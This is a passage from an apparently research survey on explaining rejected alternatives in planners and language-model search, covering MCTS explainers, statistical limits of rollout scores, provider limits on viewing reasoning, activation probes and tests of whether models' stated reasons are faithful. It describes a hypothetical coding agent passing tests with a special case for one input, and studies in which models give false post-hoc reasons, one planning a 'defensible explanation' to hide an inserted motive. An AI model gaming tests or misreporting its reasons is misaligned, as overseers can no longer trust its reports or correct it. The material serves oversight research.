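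The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and scored the explanations with FactCC, an automatic test of factual consistency. Llama 3.1's explanations passed 26% of the time without the logic and 68% with it. For the GPT models, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. Grounding the answers in the tree helped, but more than a quarter of the grounded answers still failed.

*LogiEx* (2026) extends this approach by letting users ask conditional questions, such as whether a vehicle is still the best choice if there is congestion. Each question triggers a new search under that condition.

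### What people made of the explanations

An, Baier and colleagues asked 82 people to rate explanations of five routing decisions. Participants rated the logic-based texts above both a map and a drawing of the search tree for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in assessing the planner's reliability. The advantage was larger among the roughly 40% who knew nothing about MCTS. *LogiEx* similarly reports that practitioners preferred its explanations to the other forms. These studies measure what people liked. The first asked participants whether an explanation helped them assess reliability, but did not test whether they could tell a good assignment from a bad one.

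A smaller study gives a reason to doubt such ratings. In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) showed 22 people nine kinds of explanation for moves in SameGame, a puzzle about clearing coloured blocks. Explanations based on search statistics, such as scores and visit counts, averaged 2.47 out of 5 for usefulness, while those based on features of the board, such as the size of the colour groups, averaged 3.79. Each kind of explanation came with a different board, so differences between the boards may account for part of the gap.

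Sironi and colleagues also wrote one deceptive explanation, which gave bad reasons for the recommended move and good reasons for the rejected one. It scored 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness, and was rated more useful than every explanation based on statistics alone. They suspect that its length made it seem thorough and kept people from checking whether the reasons fitted the recommendation. Most participants rated themselves as experts in AI, though few knew the game well.

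### When the tree does not hold the answer

Sironi and colleagues also warn that MCTS may visit rejected moves too rarely to support a reliable "why not" explanation. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, make this problem a separate step in their explainer. They also drop the formal logic, because experts have to revise its question types, templates and scoring functions for each new task. Their system has five parts:

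1. **Recorded tree.** At each decision, the system saves every state in the tree with its visit count, estimated value, available actions and outcomes.
2. **Reading of the question.** A language model, Llama 3.3, extracts the type of question and the state, action or path it concerns.
3. **Evidence check.** A set of hand-written rules decides whether the saved tree contains enough evidence for an answer. If not, it identifies the missing or thin branch.
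4. **Targeted expansion.** The planner runs more simulations from that branch, without rebuilding the rest of the tree.
5. **Answer.** The language model writes an explanation from the question and the statistics.

The dispatcher's tool restarted a search only when the user chose the right question, whereas this system is supposed to detect on its own that the evidence is missing.

Lu and colleagues tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent that often slips sideways must reach a goal without falling into a hole. They wrote 21 questions, paired each with a saved tree, and marked which questions could be answered from the paired tree.

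| Test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 |
| State | 20 of 21 |
| Action | 15 of 21 |
| Path | 19 of 21 |
| Whether the tree holds enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
| Answer passes all grounding checks | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |

The perfect score for the evidence check is encouraging, but it comes from a few questions that the researchers wrote themselves, in one simple game. They did not test the expansion separately, reasoning that the earlier steps already determine where it starts. But those steps got the action wrong in 6 of 21 questions, which could send the extra simulations to the wrong branch.

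The 71.4% is also a lenient measure, because the grounding checks use keywords to detect whether the answer mentions the agent's action, the user's action and the risk. They don't test whether the statements are true. The paper also gives slightly different counts of the answers that mentioned the agent's action, with 15 in its text and 16 in its table.

The one answer that Lu and colleagues print in full shows how much such checks can miss. The question is why the agent chose to move left, and the answer given is that it rejected moving down because of its high risk, 34.1%. A few lines later, the supporting data list the risk of moving down as 78.4% and the risk of moving left as 58.4%. If 34.1% were right, moving down would be safer than moving left, so its risk would be a reason to prefer it.

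The 34.1% risk appears impossible under the rules of the game. On the standard four-by-four board, the agent's square lies between two holes, and an attempt to move down slips sideways into one of them two times out of three. A user who didn't work this out would have two incompatible figures and no way to choose between them, while a keyword check would pass the answer because it mentions risk.

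As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the answer also omits the fourth action, moving up, with no indication of whether it was unavailable, neglected or forgotten. It gives a visit count, 363, only for the chosen move. The average values of moving left and moving right are close, at −0.733 and −0.761, and without a visit count for moving right, the user can't tell whether the difference is meaningful.

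An explainer for this kind of search must therefore be able to report, "This alternative was not examined enough to judge." The systems above provide proofs of wins and losses, confidence intervals, and a check on the evidence before the language model starts writing. With these, an explainer could report that the Connect Four move loses even though it was visited only five times, that step C is worse than step A based on eight rollouts, and that one failed rollout gives almost no information about step B. Ordinary code should also copy the counts into the explanation so that the language model can't alter them.

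Targeted expansion could then run another 30 rollouts from step B. About three quarters of them would probably pass, and the explainer could report that B does about as well as A. But the agent dropped B because of a single failed rollout, so an honest answer would give both that reason and the new evidence.

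## Whether the planning methods carry over to language-model search

Planners and search-based language models both generate alternatives, score them and keep one. This suggests that methods for explaining a planner's rejections should also work for language models. The argument depends on five premises, all of which a classical planner can meet:

1. The task has an explicit model that anyone can use to check a rejected alternative.
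2. People can describe the alternatives in a fixed vocabulary.
3. The program keeps a record of its search.
4. The program can run again with the user's alternative imposed on it.
5. A score means the same thing each time.

The planning methods have different requirements. Building the user's alternative and comparing it with the chosen plan requires a task model, a shared vocabulary and a way to re-run the search. Listing conflicts between goals requires a task model precise enough to prove that no plan exists. Finding reasons in a search tree requires a record of the search and meaningful scores.

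### The task model and the vocabulary

Sharon points out that in language-model search, the text written so far only implies a situation. Two branches with different wording can lead to the same situation, and a program can't detect the duplicate unless it can recover the situation from the text. An overseer who asks why the model rejected B may therefore be asking about an idea that the model kept in a different wording.

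Without explicit rules, nobody can prove that an alternative is impossible. The strongest answers in planning, such as "no plan delivers all three parcels", are therefore unavailable when the task is described only in English.

The vocabulary is a problem because a language model can write almost anything. With 50,000 tokens (word fragments) to choose from, for example, there are about $10^{94}$ possible reasoning steps that are 20 tokens long. A foil such as "repair the real fault" covers a huge number of them, and someone has to judge which ones.

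Sharon lists four kinds of constraint that designers can use to narrow the possible steps. They can restrict steps to a domain's legal actions, to a formal grammar, to a maximum length, or to those that an external checker accepts in the current situation. With a list of legal moves, a foil is as definite as it is in chess. An external checker also restores part of the task model, because other people can verify why it rejected a step.

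### The record and the re-run

Planning research sets a high standard for recording the reasons behind a plan. Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, modified the SHOP3 planner to record why each part of a plan is there as it builds the plan. The modified planner links each choice to the part of the task description that justifies it, and each precondition to the action or information source that establishes it. In their example, an aircraft and a rover can each photograph a target, and the rover's part of the plan relies on a terrain map with a confidence of only 0.20. A user can remove a source such as the map and see which parts of the plan lose their support.

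A program that runs a language-model search can also keep a thorough record. In the systems Sharon describes, the program controls the search and calls the language model only to propose or rate steps, so it can save every branch and score, but it can't save links like those in SHOP3. The coding agent's log would include step B's score of 12 of 16, but not which features of B led to the four failures. For a single chain of thought, the text is the only record.

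An overseer can in principle re-run the search with a foil by inserting the foil's text at the point of decision and letting the model continue from there. This forced-foil re-run is weaker than the planner's version for three reasons. The model continues differently each time, so one re-run shows little. A forced branch may fail because the model carried out a good idea badly. Finally, no number of failures proves that the alternative was impossible.

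Where the overseer inserts the foil can also matter. In the tree-writing model that Kim and colleagues trained, each option at a decision point depends on the options already listed there. Adding a foil at the top of the list could change all the others, so the re-run would no longer compare the foil with the original options.

The fifth premise fails in most language-model searches. A plan's cost is a fixed sum, but reasoning steps have no natural definition of either the cost so far or the estimated remaining cost, as Sharon notes. Some searches also mix correctness with qualities such as fluency.

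The table shows how each form of search fares if the overseer has full access to the system. The last three rows describe arrangements that restore some of the premises.

| Form of search | Explicit task model | Fixed vocabulary | Record | Re-run with a foil | Stable scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | No | Only with a list of legal steps | Every branch and score, if saved | Yes, by sampling | No |
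| Beam search | No | Only with a list of legal steps | Branches up to where they were cut | Yes, by sampling | No |
| Parallel attempts | No | For short final answers | Every complete attempt, if saved | Yes, by sampling | No, votes vary between runs |
| Single chain of thought | No | No | The text alone | Yes, by editing the text | Usually no scores at all |
| Search for a formal proof | Yes | Yes | Depends on the search | Yes, by sampling | For finished proofs |
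| Code with tests | Partly | For properties a program can check | Depends on the search | Yes, by sampling | For finished patches |
| Language model paired with a planner | Yes, once translated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What proofs, tests and planners restore

In formal mathematics, a proof checker applies explicit rules to every line. If a finished attempt fails, the checker can identify the faulty line, which is a conclusive reason to reject the attempt. Rejecting an unfinished attempt is harder to justify. The model was right to drop a branch if someone proves that an intermediate claim it needs is false, but if the model merely failed to prove the claim, it may have dropped a good branch.

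With code, the overseer can run a rejected patch and compare it with the chosen one. A test normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same patch, so a finished patch's score is stable, but the score of a first step can vary because it averages over the patches the agent happened to write next. Tests are also only a partial model of the task, since they cover only the inputs that somebody wrote down.

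Pairing a language model with a planner restores the most premises that the planning methods depend on. In LLM+P, a system that Sharon discusses, the language model only translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal planning task, and a classical planner then solves it. Every method from the earlier sections applies unchanged to the translated task. However, if the translation leaves out a requirement, the explanation will be correct for a task that differs from the original problem. The approach also works only for problems that fit cleanly into a planning language. Because the planner does the searching, the approach doesn't help explain a search that the language model conducts itself.

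### The methods applied to the coding agent

The coding agent chose step A, a special case for one test input, over step B, a real repair. An overseer who wants to know what B would have led to can force it:

1. Restore the code and the conversation to the moment before the choice.
2. Insert step B as the agent's next step.
3. Let the agent continue to a finished repair many times.
4. Do the same from step A, so that both steps get equal treatment.
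5. Run all the finished repairs on the visible tests and on new inputs.

If the overseer uses only the visible tests on the re-run, A and B again come out about equal. A's repairs fail on the new inputs and B's succeed, which exposes the special case. Reading a patch from each step side by side would probably expose it too. The re-run therefore helps by producing finished repairs to examine, but its pass rates add information only if the overseer has a better test than the agent had.

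The overseer could instead forbid step A and let the agent choose again. The agent might then write the same special case in another form, such as a table of known answers. Krarup and colleagues' warehouse planner similarly satisfied a constraint by putting a pallet on a shelf and immediately picking it up again.

An overseer who thinks of step D can force the agent to take it too. If most of the resulting repairs work on new inputs, D was worth considering. If they fail, either D is a bad idea or this agent is bad at carrying it out. The result doesn't explain why the generator never proposed D, but the overseer can estimate how likely the generator was to propose it. If none of 100 further proposals includes D, its probability on each attempt is probably below 3%.

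A different approach is to compare the agent's 31 passing repairs (13 from A, 12 from B and 6 from C) by their plan properties. Suppose a program checks each repair for the property "contains the exact input used in the failing test" and finds it in all 13 repairs from A and none of the 12 from B. The check reveals the special case in A's repairs. The repairs from B also prove that a repair can pass the visible tests without a special case, since one example is enough to prove two properties compatible.

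In planning, two properties conflict when no possible plan has both. A sample of repairs can't prove that. Even if all 31 passing repairs shared some property, up to about 9% of the passing repairs that the same process would write could still lack it (at 95% confidence), and so could repairs that the process would never write. The overseer can therefore report only that a combination did not turn up in the sample.

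The same list can help an overseer notice D, even though D isn't on it. If the overseer suspects that the fault is in the configuration file, and none of the 48 rollouts touched that file, they have found an option the agent ignored.

Model reconciliation raises the question of whose model needs correcting. Telling the overseer about A's special case fills a gap in their model, but they will still prefer B. The evaluator also needs correcting, and once it has tests with new inputs, it ranks B first. Neither correction would add D to the options, because the generator didn't propose it and the evaluator scores only what the generator proposes.

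### How much a difference in score can show

For A's 13 passes out of 16 and B's 12, the standard error, meaning the typical size of the chance variation in the difference between the two pass rates, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8125 \times 0.1875}{16} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{16}} \approx 0.15.$$

The observed difference is 0.0625, less than half of that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to +0.35, so the data fit a large advantage for B almost as well as a large advantage for A. Even if the two measured rates were the true rates, B would beat A in about 26% of repeat runs and tie in another 16%.

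To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at the usual 5% significance level, the agent would need the following number of rollouts for each step:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_A - p_B)^2} \approx 680.$$

That is more than 40 times the number it used. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number required.

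Measurements on real models show that this problem is common. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, estimated a model's chance of reaching the right answer before and after each reasoning step, using 16 rollouts at each point. Across five sets of competition mathematics problems, they could distinguish the change from noise for 24.0% of steps with Qwen3-14B, 18.7% with gpt-oss-20b and 2.3% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The gpt-oss-20b figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.9% to 47.2%. They calculate that detecting a typical change of 0.05 would require about 1,600 rollouts at each point.

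These figures compare successive points in one line of reasoning, whereas the coding agent compared rival steps from the same starting point. The arithmetic is the same, but the gaps may differ. Xiong and colleagues also sampled 27 rival first steps for one problem and ran 16 rollouts from each. Half of the steps had a success rate of about 94% or higher, and only two were at or below 50%. If that pattern is typical, a few rollouts are enough to identify the occasional bad step but not to rank the many good ones.

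Step C fits this pattern. It passed 6 of 16, and its gap from A is nearly three standard errors, so C seems to do worse on the visible tests. The fixed cut-off at half is less reliable, because a step with a true pass rate of 60% would fall below it about 14% of the time.

Small drops in the chance of success can also add up to a clear one. In one chain of reasoning that Xiong and colleagues followed, the chance of success fell from 0.891 to 0.188, but they could not distinguish the drop at any single step from noise. An explainer could truthfully report that this branch had gone wrong, but not which step caused the failure.

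Trained evaluators avoid some of this noise by scoring a step directly, but they may have learned the wrong distinction. An evaluator that recognises hard problems can look accurate across many problems and still be poor at choosing between two steps on the same problem. Xiong and colleagues found that the first ability doesn't guarantee the second. When they trained a model to reject its own bad steps, accuracy was 64.6% if the training included pairs of steps from the same starting point and 58.5% if it didn't. Accuracy was 54.5% both without rejections and with random ones.

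The trained rejections were useful on average, but the evaluator gave only a score for each. On one problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it rejected a step that wrongly assumed an extra constraint on a grid of numbers. The paper identifies this mistake from the step's text. The mistake is a good reason to reject the step, but the score doesn't show whether the evaluator responded to it or to something else.

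"It scored lower" correctly states why an alternative was rejected whenever the selection rule used the score. It is a good reason only if the gap would appear again in a repeat run and the score measures what the overseer wants. Probably only the first condition holds for C against A, and neither holds for B against A. Running 680 rollouts per step would make the scores more repeatable, but it wouldn't change what they measure, so if A kept its lead, the overseer would have stronger evidence for a worse repair. An honest explanation would be that the agent chose A because it passed one more rollout, that this gap is too small to show that A is better even on the visible tests, and that the tests don't check other inputs.

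### What providers let an overseer see

So far the overseer has had full access, but customers of the leading AI companies have much less. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers that covers GPT-5.5, explains that the model considers multiple approaches in "reasoning tokens" before it answers. Developers can see how many of these tokens the model used and can request a summary, but they can't see the tokens themselves. Vercel, which gives developers access to many companies' models, documents the same summary option, using the newer GPT-6 Astra as its example.

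According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Anthropic's models also have no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but current models leave it out by default. On several of them, the system may refuse a request to reveal the reasoning in the answer. Anthropic states that the summary keeps the key ideas, but it could easily omit an alternative that the model considered for one sentence and dropped.

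Access has narrowed over time. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. But most models and providers do return their reasoning, according to *Reasoning Tokens*, a guide from OpenRouter, another service that connects developers to many models. OpenAI itself publishes gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to work with the full reasoning text.

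If OpenAI or Anthropic runs several attempts in parallel internally and delivers one, none of their settings for displaying reasoning will show the customer the others. A customer who runs the attempts themselves can save every final answer, but with these companies' models they will get at most a summary of the reasoning behind each.

Forced-foil re-runs are also harder on hosted models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on conversations that contain earlier reasoning, which developers send back in encrypted form. The system returns an error if the developer has changed any instruction, tool or message that came before that reasoning. Developers can choose to have the reasoning removed instead, but the model then continues without it. The check applies to all customers using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since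 August 31, 2026.

Anthropic introduced the check because an edited conversation could trick Claude into printing its reasoning, which other developers could then train on to copy Claude's abilities. As a side effect, an outside overseer can't replay the original reasoning with one earlier detail changed. They can still add a message asking the agent to try B, but by then the agent has already seen its own case for A. They can also start a new conversation that includes B from the beginning, but that tests a different run.

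Anthropic doesn't support forcing a particular action, such as a call to a certain tool, on several recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Models that do accept a forced call make it without thinking first, so the re-run leaves out the deliberation the overseer wanted to study.

These limits affect regulation as well as customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists chain-of-thought monitoring among twenty possible ways to govern AI systems in use. An outside body could monitor rejected alternatives this way only if it had more access than customers now get.

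### Tools that summarise branches

Even when the full reasoning is available, its length can make it hard to follow. Several recent tools turn the reasoning into a diagram. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and Wallinger (2025) compared two interactive views of a model's reasoning with the raw text. People understood the reasoning more accurately with either view and felt that the task took less effort. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) and *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) present tools that let users steer the reasoning as well as view it.

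Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningLens*, built the tool that comes closest to summarizing rejected branches. It splits a reasoning trace at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively". A language model then groups the pieces into larger blocks, labels each one (for example as backtracking or checking) and connects them into a tree. A user can open a block to see the individual steps. The tool can also combine many traces into a profile of a model's habits, such as how often it backtracks.

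The tree contains errors. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models in this role on 130 traces. The models labeled 71% to 80% of the blocks correctly, and their trees scored 68 to 72 out of 100 for similarity to the reference trees. These scores partly measure agreement between models, because another language model, GPT-5.4, drew the reference trees before people reviewed them. The tool also checks the reasoning for mistakes. With the best of the five models, it found 88% of the needless repetitions that the researchers had planted, but only 48% of the logical errors.

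For an overseer, the missed logical errors are the more serious weakness, because a faulty inference may lead a model to abandon a good branch. The tool would show that the model backtracked, but about half the time it might not flag the reason as wrong. The profiles carry a further risk because the tool merges similar lines of reasoning before it summarises them, and a special case could look similar in outline to a real repair.

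Developers can also design models whose reasoning is easier to follow. Kim and colleagues' model, for example, writes its search as a labelled tree. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write several streams of text at once, each of which can draw on what the others have already written. The larger model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, has one stream for input, one for its answer and eight for internal thoughts.

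Su and colleagues gave the model everyday scenarios in which it was under pressure to leave out a relevant concern. Such a concern appeared in its internal streams but not in its answer 44% of the time, compared with 6% for the original model. In a separate test, another language model read the reasoning to identify which of six kinds of covert behaviour it showed. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 44%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

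The eight streams also have assigned roles and are not competing solutions. An overseer might find a worry about special cases in one stream, but would not find step B worked out in full. Using the format for search would mean giving each competing solution its own stream, which Su and colleagues did not test.

### Looking for rejected options inside the network

A model may also consider an option without writing it down. Researchers have looked for traces of such options in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

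In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find a path through graphs that each had two correct paths and a decoy. On the problems the models solved, the researchers measured how much information the activations before the answer contained about the correct path the model did not take. On short paths, the activations contained 6.3 to 7.6 times as much information about that path as about the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was only 1.5 to 1.8.

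The models therefore retained some information about good alternatives they didn't use. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution that their method averages over many problems and can't interpret a single one, so it could not show whether an agent considered B on a particular occasion. The information may also come from the models' general processing of the graph in their input rather than from weighing the two paths.

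*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) examines this second problem in detail. A probe, a small program trained to read information from activations, may identify an unchosen option for uninteresting reasons. For instance, if there are only a few candidates, a probe that detects the chosen one can identify the unchosen one by elimination.

Sion's first test failed. The probe identified the unchosen paths correctly in 2.0% of pairs of problems, compared with 19.5% for a simple baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. For a later test, Sion built pairs of problems in which the choice and the candidates stayed the same but a different unchosen option led onward, so the probe could not find the answer by elimination. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

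A different probe might have found a representation of the alternatives, so Sion does not conclude that the model had none. Even a successful probe would show only that the information was present. To establish that a rejected option influenced the choice, researchers would have to alter the model's representation of that option and check whether the choice changed. Sion proposes this experiment but has not yet run it.

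## Whether a model's stated reason for a rejection is the real one

An overseer can also ask the model why it rejected an alternative. Suppose the coding agent answers that step B edits a file other programs share, so it could break something. That may be true, but the search dropped B only because B passed one fewer rollout than A.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reports what produced the decision. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that language models' explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

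### Leaving out a cause and citing a false one

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that did not. The coding agent's explanation is both incomplete and unsound, because it leaves out the scores and cites a shared file that had no influence on the rejection.

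Formally, $C$ is the set of facts in the question, and $E \subseteq C$ is the set of facts given in the explanation as reasons for the answer. The explanation is complete if $E$ contains every fact in $C$ that has a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every fact in $E$ has such an effect.

Luo and colleagues illustrate incompleteness with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 had to choose the better-qualified of two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, and the model preferred B in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the two genders and changed nothing else, it preferred B in only 30%. Its explanations usually cited the candidates' skills and often their age, but never their gender.

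Most tests of faithfulness work like this experiment. Nobody can read a model's true reasons directly, so researchers change one thing in the input, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cautions that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between runs on the same input.

### Why the reason may come after the choice

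A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so if it writes its verdict first, its explanation continues a text that already contains the verdict. Judge models, which are language models that evaluate other models' answers, often work in this order. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, for example, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) told six judge models to output the number of the better response and then a short reason.

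Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows how misleading a model's later report can be. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, saw ten numbered options, and the prompt told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When the models were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

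When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models could report it, giving it about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov let random sampling pick an option and added it to the conversation, the models kept that option about 99% of the time, and their explanations justified it. When the conversation already contained both a choice and a reason, the models reported that reason. An explanation written after the choice can therefore be accurate, but its fit with the choice is no evidence of its accuracy.

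Sometimes a model has no reason to report because it rejected an alternative by chance during sampling. Shkolnikov also asked the models factual questions about a log they had just read. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Similarly, a judge that slightly prefers B can pick A by chance and then explain why A is better.

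When ordinary code makes the choice, as it did for the coding agent, the language model can repeat the scores if they are in its context. If they aren't, its explanation is a guess about why the code made that choice.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested what happens when a model receives a false account of its own choice. The method comes from psychology, where people who are handed the option they turned down often justify it as if they had picked it. In Wu's version, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then saw the other one labelled as their choice. They missed 91% of the swaps.

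Wu then told fifteen language-model judges, in a friendly tone, that they had preferred the response they had actually rejected. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu told it that it had preferred A, it praised A for staying focused and criticised B for introducing a confusing tangent.

This was not typical of the fifteen models. Nine accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Those figures come from conversations in which the model could still see its original reasoning. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the verdict, acceptance rose significantly in four models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false account. Models accepted false accounts more often when their first preference had been weak, which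 is also when a search is most likely to have picked between two alternatives by chance.

### Supplying the fact that the rejected candidate lacked

An experimenter can sometimes test a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate. If the model says it rejected the candidate because their profile lacks some fact, the experimenter can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran this test on six small open models.

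Each question came with four or six candidates, each with a short profile. The model picked one, then named a candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile. One question was whether the director of *The Hole* or the director of *Nootrukku Nooru* died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, a different film on the list, because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then asked the question again under five conditions.

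| Sentence added | Profile it was added to | New choice in this example |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The missing fact | The rejected candidate | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| An irrelevant sentence | The rejected candidate | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| The missing fact | A candidate the model had not mentioned | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| An irrelevant sentence | A candidate the model had not mentioned | *Nootrukku Nooru* |

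The sentence that supplied the missing fact came from another candidate's profile with the name changed, so it was usually untrue. That doesn't matter for the test, because the model's stated reason was only that the profile lacked such a statement. The irrelevant sentence was about as long. Each new question started a fresh conversation, so the earlier rejection was not in the model's context. With no edit, the models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 items, so any change came from the added sentence.

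The stated reason passed the test in this example, but the overall results are weaker. The table below covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). In each cell, the first number is how many items had the model choosing the edited candidate only in the first of the two conditions, and the second number is how many had it doing so only in the second condition. The *p*-values are corrected for the twelve comparisons in the study.

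| Comparison | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (*p* = 0.02) | 32 to 15 (*p* = 0.15) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (*p* = 0.24) | 22 to 5 (*p* = 0.02) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 (*p* = 0.24) | 51 to 25 (*p* = 0.03) |
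| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (*p* = 0.35) | 36 to 9 (*p* = 0.0008) |

The best evidence that stated reasons matter is the first result, 25 to 7, an odds ratio of $25/7 \approx 3.57$ (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). It remains significant when any one of the three models is left out. The effect is smaller than the ratio suggests, because the missing fact came out ahead of the irrelevant sentence by only 18 items out of about 380, or roughly 5 percentage points.

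Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect a different effect, the effect of adding the same fact to a candidate the model had not mentioned. If the model were applying the fact as a general criterion, adding it should help any candidate that lacks it. After correction, this comparison was not significant with four candidates but was significant with six, though only because of Mistral. Three other models showed neither effect clearly, but there were too few items to rule either out.

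In the strongest result, which used six candidates, adding an identical irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate changed the model's choice far more often than adding it to an unmentioned one. This may be because the candidate a model names as rejected is usually its second choice. Before any edit, these candidates had about twice the probability of the unmentioned ones, so a smaller change could move them into first place. A narrower check on candidates with similar starting probabilities neither confirmed this explanation nor ruled it out. Either way, an overseer who adds the missing fact and sees the model switch may be wrong to conclude that the stated reason was real, because any edit to the runner-up might have had the same effect.

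The first result also has a weakness, because the two kinds of added sentence differed in how naturally they fitted the profile. Among the third of items where they differed least, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant.

Rastogi also found, without needing a second run, that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact that the model described as missing. The figure is approximate because it came from simple text-matching rules, some of which made errors. A false complaint can still be faithful, since a model that overlooked a date may really have rejected the candidate for lacking one. In that case the rejection rests on a misreading, which an overseer can discover by checking the complaint against the profile.

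These results cover one set of questions and a handful of facts, mostly dates of birth and death, parents and film directors. The six models come from about three independent families. They were also asked for their reasons. In a pilot, models named a rejected candidate's defect in 72.5% of cases when asked to, but in only 20.8% when not. Asking again produces a second decision, so even a clear success would leave open whether the stated reason caused the first, as Rastogi acknowledges.

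### Inserting a reason and asking for it back

The opposite approach is to plant the cause, so that the experimenters know the true reason in advance. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (a different group from the one behind RAP), did this with three open reasoning models. They worked as follows:

1. They asked for a list that nearly always includes a certain item, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Over 99% of the models' ordinary lists contained the expected item, here Einstein.
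2. They inserted a reason to leave the item out into the model's own reasoning text, and let the model continue from there.
3. They asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

An extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans, while a plausible one was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The experiment used 50 such questions, with 100 answers per model for each kind of reason.

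| Model | Left the item out (extreme) | Gave the inserted reason (extreme) | Left the item out (plausible) | Gave the inserted reason (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the lists, so a model's written reasoning can be a real cause of its answer. But when asked to explain their lists, the models seldom mentioned the inserted text. They often gave other reasons, such as a preference for a diversity of fields or for scientists who worked later in the century.

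The rates for plausible reasons may be too low. According to the paper's method, the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but the reported results cover all 30,000 answers. If the results do cover all of them, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% was calculated from a total that includes many lists that did contain the item, and its rate for real omissions could be as high as 63%. The rates for extreme reasons would barely change.

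The obvious objection is that inserted thoughts aren't natural. A model wouldn't ordinarily write in capital letters that it hates humans, and developers train models not to repeat such statements to users. The low reporting rates for extreme reasons may therefore reflect that training more than a general inability to report a cause. The results for plausible reasons are the better guide to ordinary rejections, such as those based on a test score, and they differ widely among the three models.

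Hao and colleagues reply in part by comparing the effects of putting the same text in two places. DeepSeek-R1 attributed the omission to the user when the text was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the text was in the reasoning. This makes the inserted thought more like a natural one, though the evidence is a single case study.

In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning before the follow-up answer mentioned the inserted motive, described it as something the model could not reveal, and included a plan to give a "defensible explanation". The true reason was so available to the model when it wrote the false one. However, its instructions had said that the user couldn't see its reasoning, which may have encouraged the secrecy.

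### Judges that justify their verdicts

Many searches use a language model to evaluate alternatives, so tests of language models as judges are relevant here. Marioriyad and colleagues gave their six judges pairs of responses with an irrelevant label on each, such as "old (1950)" or "new (2025)", then swapped the labels and asked again. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an earlier, similar test with labels for source and date.

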